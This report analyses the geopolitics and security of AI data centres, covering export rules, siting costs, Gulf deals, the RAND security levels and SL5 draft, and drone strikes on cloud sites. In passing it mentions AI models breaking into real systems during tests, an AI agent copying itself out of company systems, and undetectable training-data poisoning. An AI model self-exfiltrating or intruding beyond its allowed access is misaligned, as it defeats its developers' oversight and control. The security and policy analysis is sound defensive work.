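Developers still want gigawatts because they need compute for the final training run, for serving customers and for experiments to find better algorithms. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with more of it can therefore expect faster algorithmic progress, although its discoveries may leak. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched OpenAI's o1 model just over four months after OpenAI released it. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips,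 never money.

Some evidence suggests that losing compute would slow a developer's releases. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, rents chips abroad. According to unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to those chips.

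The first premise therefore holds better for a country's total compute than for any single cluster. A government that guarded only the largest training site could miss much of what keeps its developers ahead, and a rival with a few medium-sized sites could still train a strong model.

### From capability to power

Evidence for the second premise is less direct. CSIS's *Powering Innovation* calls access to compute a critical determinant of productivity growth and national competitiveness. The effect of compute is hard to separate from the effects of capital and skilled workers, since places with a lot of compute usually have plenty of both. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare AI to air power, where a country that buys its aircraft abroad or borrows another country's airfields can lose the use of them. Their model assumes that AI is an instrument of national power, and they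 have no data that test this assumption.

A country's economic gain from AI depends mainly on how many of its firms use it, and those firms can rent it from abroad. A drug company in Madrid, for example, can use a model that runs in Texas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that firms with fast access to nearby compute can do more with AI, but they say the delay in reaching a distant server matters little for most current uses. They expect delay to matter more as robots, self-driving cars and live translation spread.

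They also warn that if AI moves income from workers to companies, countries that host none of those companies' activity could lose tax revenue. A data centre helps only if the host country taxes it. They estimate that the twenty-year tax holiday India has offered foreign operators could save the owner of one 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars.

The military case is stronger. An army that rents AI from a foreign company may lose access in a crisis, when it needs the AI most, and its requests could reveal its plans. Domestic compute reduces both risks, but only if the country also has models it can run without the foreign supplier.

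A country that supplies AI to others may also gain influence over them. Egan compares this with American influence over international payments. In 2012 the United States used that influence to have Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, and many observers credit the measure with getting Iran to negotiate. This leverage requires customers who have no good alternative, but many AI users can download open models that are only some months behind the best.

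### Location, remote access and copied weights

A government has powers over a data centre on its own soil that it lacks over one abroad. It can tax the site, inspect it, insist on a local partner or cut off the electricity. These powers let it stop the computing or make it more expensive, but to run the models itself it would need the operator's software, passwords and probably staff. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the example of a Microsoft data centre in Kenya, which still depends on imported chips and on regular updates from the companies that make the models.

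Remote access weakens the third premise, because the people using the chips may be in another country. A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips because of American export restrictions can rent them over the internet from a data centre in South-East Asia.

A host government's control also weakens when model weights are copied abroad. A developer may train a model in one country for months and then send the finished file to another within hours. If the host government later shuts the data centre, it delays the next model but does not affect copies elsewhere. Location therefore gives a government more control over future computing than over existing models.

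Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with much of the world's compute could gain leverage like that of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. They think even a single-digit share might be enough if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. But idle chips, unlike unsold oil, lose value, and developers would be reluctant to send new ones to a country that had shut down a data centre for political reasons, so a host could probably carry out the threat only once.

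### The November 2026 rule on remote use

The United States has restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On November 19, 2026, a rule extended the restrictions to remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipments.

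An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies to subsidiaries anywhere whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule sets the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's older H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so around 760 of them reach the limit. A one-gigawatt campus can hold hundreds of thousands of newer chips, so the rule applies even to customers who rent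 a tiny part of one. Operators must also add together data centres that share work over a network, so they can't stay under the limit by splitting one large customer across several small sites.

The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre starts with permitted customers and later rents to a Chinese company above the limit, the new use can require a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts recommender systems, but the same chips can train other models, so an exporter has to know how the data centre's customers are using them.

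The new rule tightens control over remote computing but does little about finished models. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced. That rule had limited chip exports worldwide and created an export category for some model weights. The new rule removes that category. A company that obtains the weights of a strong model needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it.

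### How companies choose a country

To influence where data centres go, governments need to know what companies look for. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries. It adds up the site's costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards. They assumed that the owner is a hyperscaler that pays from its own cash and replaces the chips every four years. Because many sites start on their own gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection, they averaged the results for a site that does this and one that waits for the grid before starting.

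In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion. The authors then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, of which buyers bear 60 per cent | $172 million |
| Hotter climate, with higher cooling costs | $60 million |

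They conclude that speed matters most and that governments should shorten permitting and grid queues before offering subsidies. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE comes first in their overall ranking, with a site worth 3.5 per cent more than an American one, and Germany comes last. An extra year of delay would move the United States from second place to fifth.

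Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting, which means counting later income as worth less. The paper uses a discount rate of about 6 per cent a year after inflation. At that rate, delaying $10 billion of value by a year costs 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7 per cent, of that value, which is close to the paper's result. This figure leaves out the advantage to a developer of training its next model sooner, so the true cost could be higher.

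The comparison with electricity prices is less reliable, because it depends on how profitable the site is. The paper assumes that a GPU initially rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70 per cent of the time, so it earns an average of $7 an hour over the year. In the earlier one-gigawatt example, a GPU had to earn only $2.26 an hour to cover the capital cost. By the paper's calculation, 5 per cent more revenue raises the site's value by 8.5 per cent. If that ratio works in reverse, a fall of about 11 per cent in revenue would make a year's delay no more costly than a doubling of electricity prices. The $10 rate is close to the list price for short rentals, but large customers on long contracts often pay less. At lower rental prices, speed would still matter a great deal, but cheap power would matter more than the paper suggests.

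The top two places in the ranking are also uncertain. For the United States, Epoch AI's data gave average timelines of 13 months for sites with their own power and 25 months for sites on the grid. The ranking uses 18 and 30 months to be cautious. A five-month delay costs roughly 3 per cent of a site's value, which is nearly all of the UAE's lead. The paper reports moderate to low confidence in its timelines for other countries.

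Their main ranking also leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, during which Iranian drones struck data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. In a short-war scenario, they added a six-month delay, a 10 per cent increase in all costs except computing equipment, and annual insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment. The UAE then fell 1.7 per cent behind the United States. In a prolonged-war scenario, with a year's delay and twice the extra costs, it fell 7.8 per cent behind and ranked sixth.

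### The risks of building abroad

A company that builds where it can start soonest may create risks for its home country that do not appear in its accounts. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes four such risks for the United States: theft or sabotage, legal access by the host country, dependence, and exposure to war. It does not yet estimate how likely they are because it is the first paper of a longer project. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google builds data centres abroad.

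Theft and sabotage can happen in any country, but American officials can do less about them abroad. Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that US regulators have no jurisdiction over foreign sites, so they cannot set security standards there directly. They can attach conditions to chip licences, although that works best before the chips have shipped.

Legal access means that a host government, whether an ally or a rival, can order a company to hand over data or change how it runs a data centre, and the company may have no lawful way to refuse. The CLOUD Act gives the US government a similar power over American companies abroad, so an operator could receive conflicting orders from two governments.

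Dependence on data centres abroad would let a host government threaten to disrupt them in a dispute about something else, such as trade or arms sales. Brookings compares this with American dependence on chip factories in Taiwan but thinks data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated. The United States is far from dependent on foreign sites for now, because it had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025. The risk would grow if local opposition and power shortages pushed a large share of new sites abroad.

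The host cannot promise to remove the risk of war, because the attacker is not a party to the agreement. The US government might also feel obliged to defend important American data centres in a dangerous region. A company choosing a site would consider its own insurance bill, but not what taxpayers would pay for air defences or a larger conflict.

Egan proposes that the United States and its closest allies keep the largest clusters while American companies build smaller ones elsewhere. Kaplan's figures make that line hard to draw. If a 30 MW site can train a model with 10^26 operations in three months, size is a poor guide to whether a site can produce a frontier model. Brookings instead asks which kinds of work are safe in which countries, and that probably leads to better rules. Serving customers in Frankfurt with a model that the developer can replace is less risky than storing unpublished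 research there. But a government then has to know what the site is doing, which is much harder to check than its size.

Refusing to build abroad is also risky. Egan warns that countries without access to American compute may turn to China, as many did for telephone networks. Huawei makes about 30 per cent of the world's telecommunications equipment, and the British company BT estimated that removing Huawei's equipment from its network would cost about $646 million. China cannot yet offer AI chips on the same scale, partly because of American export controls, so Egan thinks the United States has the better offer for a limited time.

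### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

The largest test of these arguments began in May 2025, when President Trump announced AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia while visiting the region. The plan for Abu Dhabi was a 5 GW campus, which The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, described as the largest AI campus outside the United States.

Under their agreement, the UAE could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, and perhaps until 2030. At the density used earlier, that is about 1.2 GW of new computing capacity a year. G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the state, would receive a fifth of the chips, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would receive the rest. For each site G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build an equivalent one in the United States.

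Under these terms, American companies would operate most of the chips, while the UAE would control the land, the electricity and the police. The matching investment would bring jobs and computing capacity to the United States and put Emirati property within reach of American courts, so both sides would lose something in a dispute.

The security terms are harder to judge because the governments had not published the details when Egan wrote in July 2025. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said there were strong guarantees against the diversion of American technology, but an earlier deal gives some reason for doubt. In 2024, G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments so that a Microsoft data centre in the UAE could receive advanced chips. The investments reportedly went to another fund under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser.

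Saudi Arabia's deals were between companies. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, arranged to buy chips for 500 MW of computing from each of Nvidia and AMD, and said it wanted American partners for a total of 6.6 GW by 2034. Unlike the UAE, Saudi Arabia has not claimed to be cutting its technology ties with China, and Huawei remains its main supplier of 5G networks.

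The agreements are still far from complete. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain equivalent to up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, a small part of the announced volumes. Epoch AI's median forecast was that the first 1.4 GW phase in Abu Dhabi would be finished by January 2028. Iran has threatened that site by name. In August 2026, Brookings was still discussing the agreements' implications "if realized".

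Electricity may also limit how much AI computing the six Gulf monarchies can host. Together they generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. A 5 GW campus running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, more than 5 per cent of that output. The region could support a few very large campuses, but it would need many more power stations to take over a large share of the world's AI computing.

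The Gulf states also influence the buildout through their investment funds. MGX, the Abu Dhabi state fund that invested in Stargate, raised close to $50 billion from regional and global investors in June 2026. It is part of a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American company, for $40 billion, and it plans a one-gigawatt campus in France with local partners. These investments earn a return wherever the computing takes place, which protects the UAE if war or export controls stop construction at home. They give the UAE less control than a domestic campus would, because the host government can regulate the site and block a sale.

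### Host countries and sovereign compute

The UAE and Saudi Arabia want AI partly to replace oil income, and the Saudi government also wants jobs for a young population. India wants models that work with its own data. An arrangement that Washington sees as excessive dependence may seem like ordinary bargaining to Abu Dhabi, for which the more pressing danger is that the United States might stop supplying chips.

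*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026), published by the Abu Dhabi research group TRENDS, argues that countries should worry more about their capacity to produce AI than about their access to it. A country that only rents AI must accept the owners' prices and conditions. American policy has made this concern more credible. Since the AI Diffusion Rule, even close allies have called for compute that does not depend on the United States.

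Governments often describe their aim as sovereign compute, meaning computing capacity that the state or its own companies control. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring it as the share of a country's total AI compute that comes from sovereign sources, with a similar measure for models. A country that uses 4 units of compute and controls 2 of them would score 0.5. If an American hyperscaler then opens a campus there with 6 more units, the score falls to 0.2, although the country has gained tax revenue and the power to inspect the site. A high score can also be a sign of weakness, since a country whose only AI system is a small public supercomputer would score 1.

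Publicly backed programmes are much smaller than private ones. India's national AI mission planned to buy 10,000 GPUs, which would need about 24 MW at the density of a current campus, while Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, was reportedly planning a 3 GW site. The European Union has promised up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. Together, the five would hold about as many chips as the UAE was supposed to import in a single year. The EU received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025 but had not started construction a year later. Stargate's campus in Texas went from its first chips to about 100,000 in the second half of 2025.

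A small programme may still be worth having. A few tens of megawatts under a government's own control could be enough to keep hospitals, courts and part of the army running on an existing AI model. That would not be enough to compete with OpenAI or Google, and the government would still have to ask Nvidia or another foreign supplier for new chips every four or five years.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would like democracies to pool their land, power, capital and chip-making equipment in a loose coalition led by the United States. Members would get investment and some influence over how companies build and use AI. The researchers consider American technology indispensable, though they acknowledge that allied governments doubt American reliability. Even if the technology is indispensable, that may not persuade allies to join, because they would find it hard to leave a coalition whose leader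 they depend on.

Brazil shows how quickly a country's position can change. In 2025, Egan named it among six countries that the United States should draw closer through AI partnerships. The November 2026 rule put it on a list with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the American government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a Brazilian company in Brazil, but not to an American company there if they meet certain reporting requirements. If Brazil's government wants its own compute, it has a new reason to look for another supplier, and China was already promising local data centres to developing countries.

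## Security of what is inside: theft and tampering

A foreign intelligence service can steal a model remotely, even if the host country taxes the data centre and controls its electricity. Protecting the model requires both confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read or copy it. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorisation. A power cut harms neither, because the files stay secret and intact. A model with full integrity can still behave badly, because its developer may have made it with faults.

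| Asset | If confidentiality fails | If integrity fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards | The model may serve someone else's aims, perhaps only in rare cases |
| Research secrets | A rival can build similar models with less compute | Engineers act on falsified results |
| Customers' data | Outsiders read what users typed or uploaded | Users receive altered answers or records |
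| Chips | An intruder reads the keys and data they hold | The chips run code that nobody approved |

The think tank New America complained that these dangers had received far less attention than the electricity AI data centres use. In a policy framework published in June, however, Anthropic (2026) counted both the theft of a powerful model's weights and their malicious modification as critical safety incidents.

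Tampering can be easier to detect than copying, because a developer can compare a model with a trusted record of it. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals. The company had also begun to sign the output its models send between internal systems, which exposed one very rare and harmless fault. Comparing a model with a trusted record would probably miss tampering during training, because the altered weights would be the ones on record.

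### Why stolen weights are unlike a stolen machine

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file that fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. If someone copies it, the developer may never find out, because the original file is still there, the service still runs and customers still pay. If thieves take a rack of 72 GPUs instead, the owner can see that it is gone, claim on the insurance and order another for about $4 million.

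Someone who steals a model gets the result of years of work, and much of what they save is the cost of research. By the earlier figures, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy a one-gigawatt campus for under three days, or about $63 million of its yearly capital cost, while the experiments that led to the run may have cost far more. The thief needs relatively few chips to run the model and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot see how the stolen copy is used or cut off a dangerous user.

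Nobody can reliably undo the theft of a model. A court can order a company to delete a file, but a foreign intelligence service will ignore the order and may have passed on copies. The stolen copy loses commercial value as better models appear, but it may remain dangerous, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so years later.

Research secrets are even smaller, since a new training method may fit on a few pages or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs. A thief would still need compute to use the method. But if better algorithms are now the main source of progress, as Kaplan argues, a developer that guards only its weights could lose much of its lead.

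### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale that rates a system by the attacker it should withstand. They described each attacker by comparing it to a similar effort.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Comparable effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
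| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4, and RAND is more cautious about what an SL5 system can do. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations at its level, but only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to thwart most operations at its own level.

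A site's security level can also fall even if its defences stay the same. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on developers' internal models, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If AI lets ten criminals do the work of a hundred, defences that met SL3 last year may no longer meet it.

RAND's report described the levels and suggested measures for each, but not in enough detail for an architect or chip designer to follow. The people who wrote it later called for a national sprint to SL5 in an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank. In March 2025, engineers and security specialists founded the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to work out the details with frontier developers, data centre operators and government experts. The result was Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5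 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and posted to a public research archive in May.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. It aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA) contributed, but they do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

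### What the draft standard demands

Thiergart and colleagues base the building on ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms in which people handle state secrets. They replace classified information with protected models and related secrets, approval of the room by a government official with approval by the company's own security chief, and government clearance with private vetting. The rest is mostly familiar from government sites. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, generally without windows, and shielding keeps radio signals in. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets.

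The draft is stricter about cables than the rules it adapts. Government sites can run encrypted traffic through ordinary cables, but the draft requires hardened, alarmed conduits for cables that carry traffic from the most sensitive systems out of the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted. It also requires machines that process protected models to be in shielded racks that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. A one-gigawatt campus has about 5,850 racks, so this could be expensive, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether every rack needs the full specification.

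The network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed software can run. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second, so a thief who defeats every other defence still needs a long time to get the weights out. If the limit were one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take 185 days to leave. The same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, enough for some 600 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. That may be tolerable for a research team, but it is far too little for a service with millions of users.

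The draft is therefore a plan for protecting models that a developer uses internally. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and whose best model is worth more for making discoveries than for serving customers. A developer that also wants to sell access to such a model over the internet must keep a copy somewhere less secure, and a thief would target that copy.

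Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the highest level also accept restrictions on later employment. Only they may enter the secure area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Visiting technicians need an escort throughout. At a campus like the one in Ohio, which expects about 2,500 permanent jobs, these rules could require hundreds of people with the highest clearance just to keep the machines repaired.

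AI chips must protect model weights even if an intruder controls the host computer. Each chip must prove its identity, reject unsigned code, encrypt what it sends to other chips and resist physical tampering. Suppliers must pass the security requirements on to their own subcontractors. Training data also counts as a supply, so data from outside is kept separate until software has screened it for content that could corrupt a model, and people review what the software flags.

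### What no operator can meet yet

No operator that relies on today's commercial chips can meet the hardware requirements. Thiergart and colleagues explain that some of the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. Buyers have to ask for better protection before a chip's design is final, and the features take years to develop.

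Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are insufficient. They also doubt that a company can vet its staff as well as a government can, or that anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the most capable states. If such links are unsafe, developers would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several campuses.

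Operators could close some of these gaps when they next replace their chips, but the buildings are expected to last for decades. A developer that leaves out shielding and secure entrances today may have to rebuild occupied halls later. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a company cannot add these features at short notice, so security is partly a decision for the investors now paying about $13 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power.

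Even a site that followed the whole draft might not qualify as SL5, because the draft still lacks many ordinary controls and the company would certify its own rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of that self-certification as an open question. The Task Force is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. These should provide better evidence of what works.

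### How well developers are protected now

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, enough to stop crime syndicates but not states. IAPS's *After Mythos* considers most of them vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well. Both are outside assessments, and no developer appears to have published an independent audit against RAND's scale. However, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds measures to protect model weights in the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic and Nvidia.

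Anthropic has published the most detail, so more is known about its weaknesses than about its rivals'. It already uses some measures that RAND associates with SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing data, although it does the latter through the network rather than the hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

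Progress on stronger isolation has been slower. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in February 2026 the company said it might build a small mock research environment under extreme security. In May it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on general improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and tested how much they slowed people down, but had left matching physical security for later. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, and to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of other improvements by July 2027.

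Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 for that situation, but their target date for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. If both estimates are right, developers will have the models that most need SL5 at least a year before they have the protection.

### Components, employees and contractors

A component's country of origin is only a rough guide to its risk. An imported steel cabinet is harmless, but a controller that accepts software updates from its foreign maker deserves attention even if the maker is honest. A buyer needs to know who could have altered the part, which systems it can reach once installed, and whether anyone would notice the change. AI chips, most of which are made in Taiwan, are the hardest case, because few buyers can use a second supplier and someone who altered a chip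 during manufacture could bypass every other defence.

Thiergart and colleagues ask buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting them, which works much better against widespread tampering than against a few targeted changes. Suppose inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If one chip in a thousand is altered, testing 3,000 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten of a campus's 420,000 GPUs are altered, the chance falls to 7 per cent. Operators therefore also need chips that let them verify what code is running.

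Insiders are hard to guard against because researchers and technicians need access to the models and machines to do their jobs. A government can check an applicant against intelligence files, but a company has to rely on public records, interviews and what the applicant discloses. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor people once it has hired them. Requiring two people to approve any operation on the model weights helps, since a spy would then need an accomplice. The same rule may also help against an AI agent that tries to copy itself out of a company's systems, a threat that Thiergart and colleagues mention but leave mostly to later drafts.

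Developers also depend on the security of outside contractors. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on the day Anthropic opened it to selected partners. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. No theft of weights was reported in either case, but both involved weaknesses partly outside Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's staff also mistakenly exposed information about Mythos in March, through a badly configured website system, and later the source code of a coding product.

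### A faster change of encryption

Developers rely on encryption to protect weights, customers' data and the links between sites. Much of today's encryption rests on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, and post-quantum encryption uses different problems. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with an earlier deadline for critical systems.

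The discovery also shows a limit of the SL5 draft, which requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. The second device helps if the first has faulty software or hardware, but not if both rely on the same flawed mathematics. Switching to new encryption also cannot protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded. If the old encryption is broken in 2030, the attacker can then read a message recorded in 2026.

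### Why a company may spend too little

Suppose stronger protection costs a developer $1 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft from 15 to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $15 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The protection is then worth $1.5 billion a year to the developer and $5 billion to everyone else, so the developer should buy it. But if the extra work delays its models, and customers worth $1 billion a year leave for rivals that skipped the work, the protection costs the developer more than it saves. If all its rivals bought the same protection, those customers would have less reason to leave.

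An agreement among companies can therefore solve the problem of competition, but it does not make them count the harm to the public. If the same protection cost $4 billion, it would save each company only $1.5 billion, so all of them would refuse, although the public would have gained another $5 billion a year. This is the stronger argument for public money or binding rules, because protection against states is likely to be expensive and much of the benefit goes to people who are not customers.

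One company's good security may also do little to protect the public. If two developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief can take the less protected one. Anthropic made a similar point in February 2026 about pausing development to add safeguards. If others carried on, it argued in a passage that Futurism quotes, "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for leaving companies alone. Developers want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, they have money and expertise, and several have published security commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices attract recruits and that rivals then copy those practices. These incentives probably explain why leading developers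 have reached something like SL3. They are weaker for SL5, where a company would pay for years to prevent a theft that its customers and recruits might never hear about.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends public investment in protection that companies cannot justify commercially, and ranks tamper-resistant hardware for storing model weights among the ten most important areas of work. The ranking comes from more than 20 experts in industry, government and research. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from the advice. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias.

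### What protection costs

No published estimate gives the full cost of SL5, but parts of it can be roughly estimated. If each of Anthropic's 150 reassigned engineers costs $600,000 a year, the total is $90 million, or about 1 per cent of the yearly capital cost of a one-gigawatt campus. Delay can cost far more. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks of a one-gigawatt campus cost nearly $1 billion in capital. The chips can do other work in the meantime, so the money lost is much less, but six weeks still matters when, as Amodei noted, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

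Rivals can keep training while one company delays, so the delay probably does little to slow the field. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks such a slowdown probably requires international coordination, because the American lead over China is far shorter. A company that delays alone may therefore give up part of its lead for a modest public benefit, which is hard to justify to its shareholders.

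Stricter isolation would slow daily research. Scientists could no longer try out code directly on a protected model, because the SL5 draft forbids interactive programming inside the enclaves and every program needs testing and a signature first. Small companies would suffer most from fixed costs such as secure buildings, and foreign rivals without similar rules might catch up. Mitch and colleagues take both objections seriously. However, rivals could also catch up by stealing the leader's models instead of doing the research themselves.

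Many models do not need SL5. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for the models it discusses, because criminals might otherwise steal the weights and publish them. Critics can also point out that free models are only some months behind the best, so a developer could spend billions guarding a model when anyone will soon be able to download one as good. This is a good argument against the highest protection for ordinary commercial models, but it is weaker for a model that could automate AI research or help make weapons. In that case, a few months' delay may be valuable, and perhaps nobody will want to publish an equivalent.

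Secrecy also makes independent safety research harder. To study how a model works inside, researchers usually need its weights, and under the SL5 draft that work can take place only in an enclave. University researchers without the right clearance would be shut out or would depend on the company's staff to run their experiments, leaving the developer to assess its own models. The security plans are partly secret too. Anthropic has removed some passages from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and shows the full version only to permanent staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

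Anthropic's answer is to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It has begun working with some and has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could fund such evaluators and protect their independence. This would restore some outside scrutiny, though only by evaluators the company chooses to let in. Each evaluator also becomes another insider who could leak or steal, so the company has to vet the people who are supposed to check it.

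## Continuity: physical attack, sabotage and who bears the loss

Bombing a data centre destroys its availability, the share of time for which a service works when people need it. The attack can stop every service inside without exposing any secrets, since encrypted disks remain unreadable. An intruder who copies model weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the data centre running.

Continuity of compute means keeping essential AI services running when a data centre is damaged or loses its connections. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a June report from a Washington think tank, uses the term for a slightly different aim, keeping the data centres themselves in operation. A hospital that can switch its AI services to another data centre within minutes does not depend on any particular building.

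### The drone strikes of March 2026

On March 1, the day after American and Israeli forces killed Iran's leader, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS site damaged it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, calls the strikes the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. The sites were general-purpose cloud facilities that could run AI, not specialised campuses like those in Ohio and Louisiana.

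AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck its facilities. It confirmed the drone strikes almost 36 hours after it first reported disruption, according to The Stack. The drones damaged the structures and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage.

Two of AWS's three availability zones in the UAE failed, along with one in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into these zones, which are separate data centres that back one another up. This protects customers against local accidents such as a fire or a power cut, as Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. If each of three zones were down 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, two or more would be down together for less than three hours a year. But an attacker with enough drones can hit two on the same morning. Many databases need a majority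 of their copies to agree before they accept a change, so a system with one copy in each of three zones can stop when two zones fail, even though a complete copy survives in the third.

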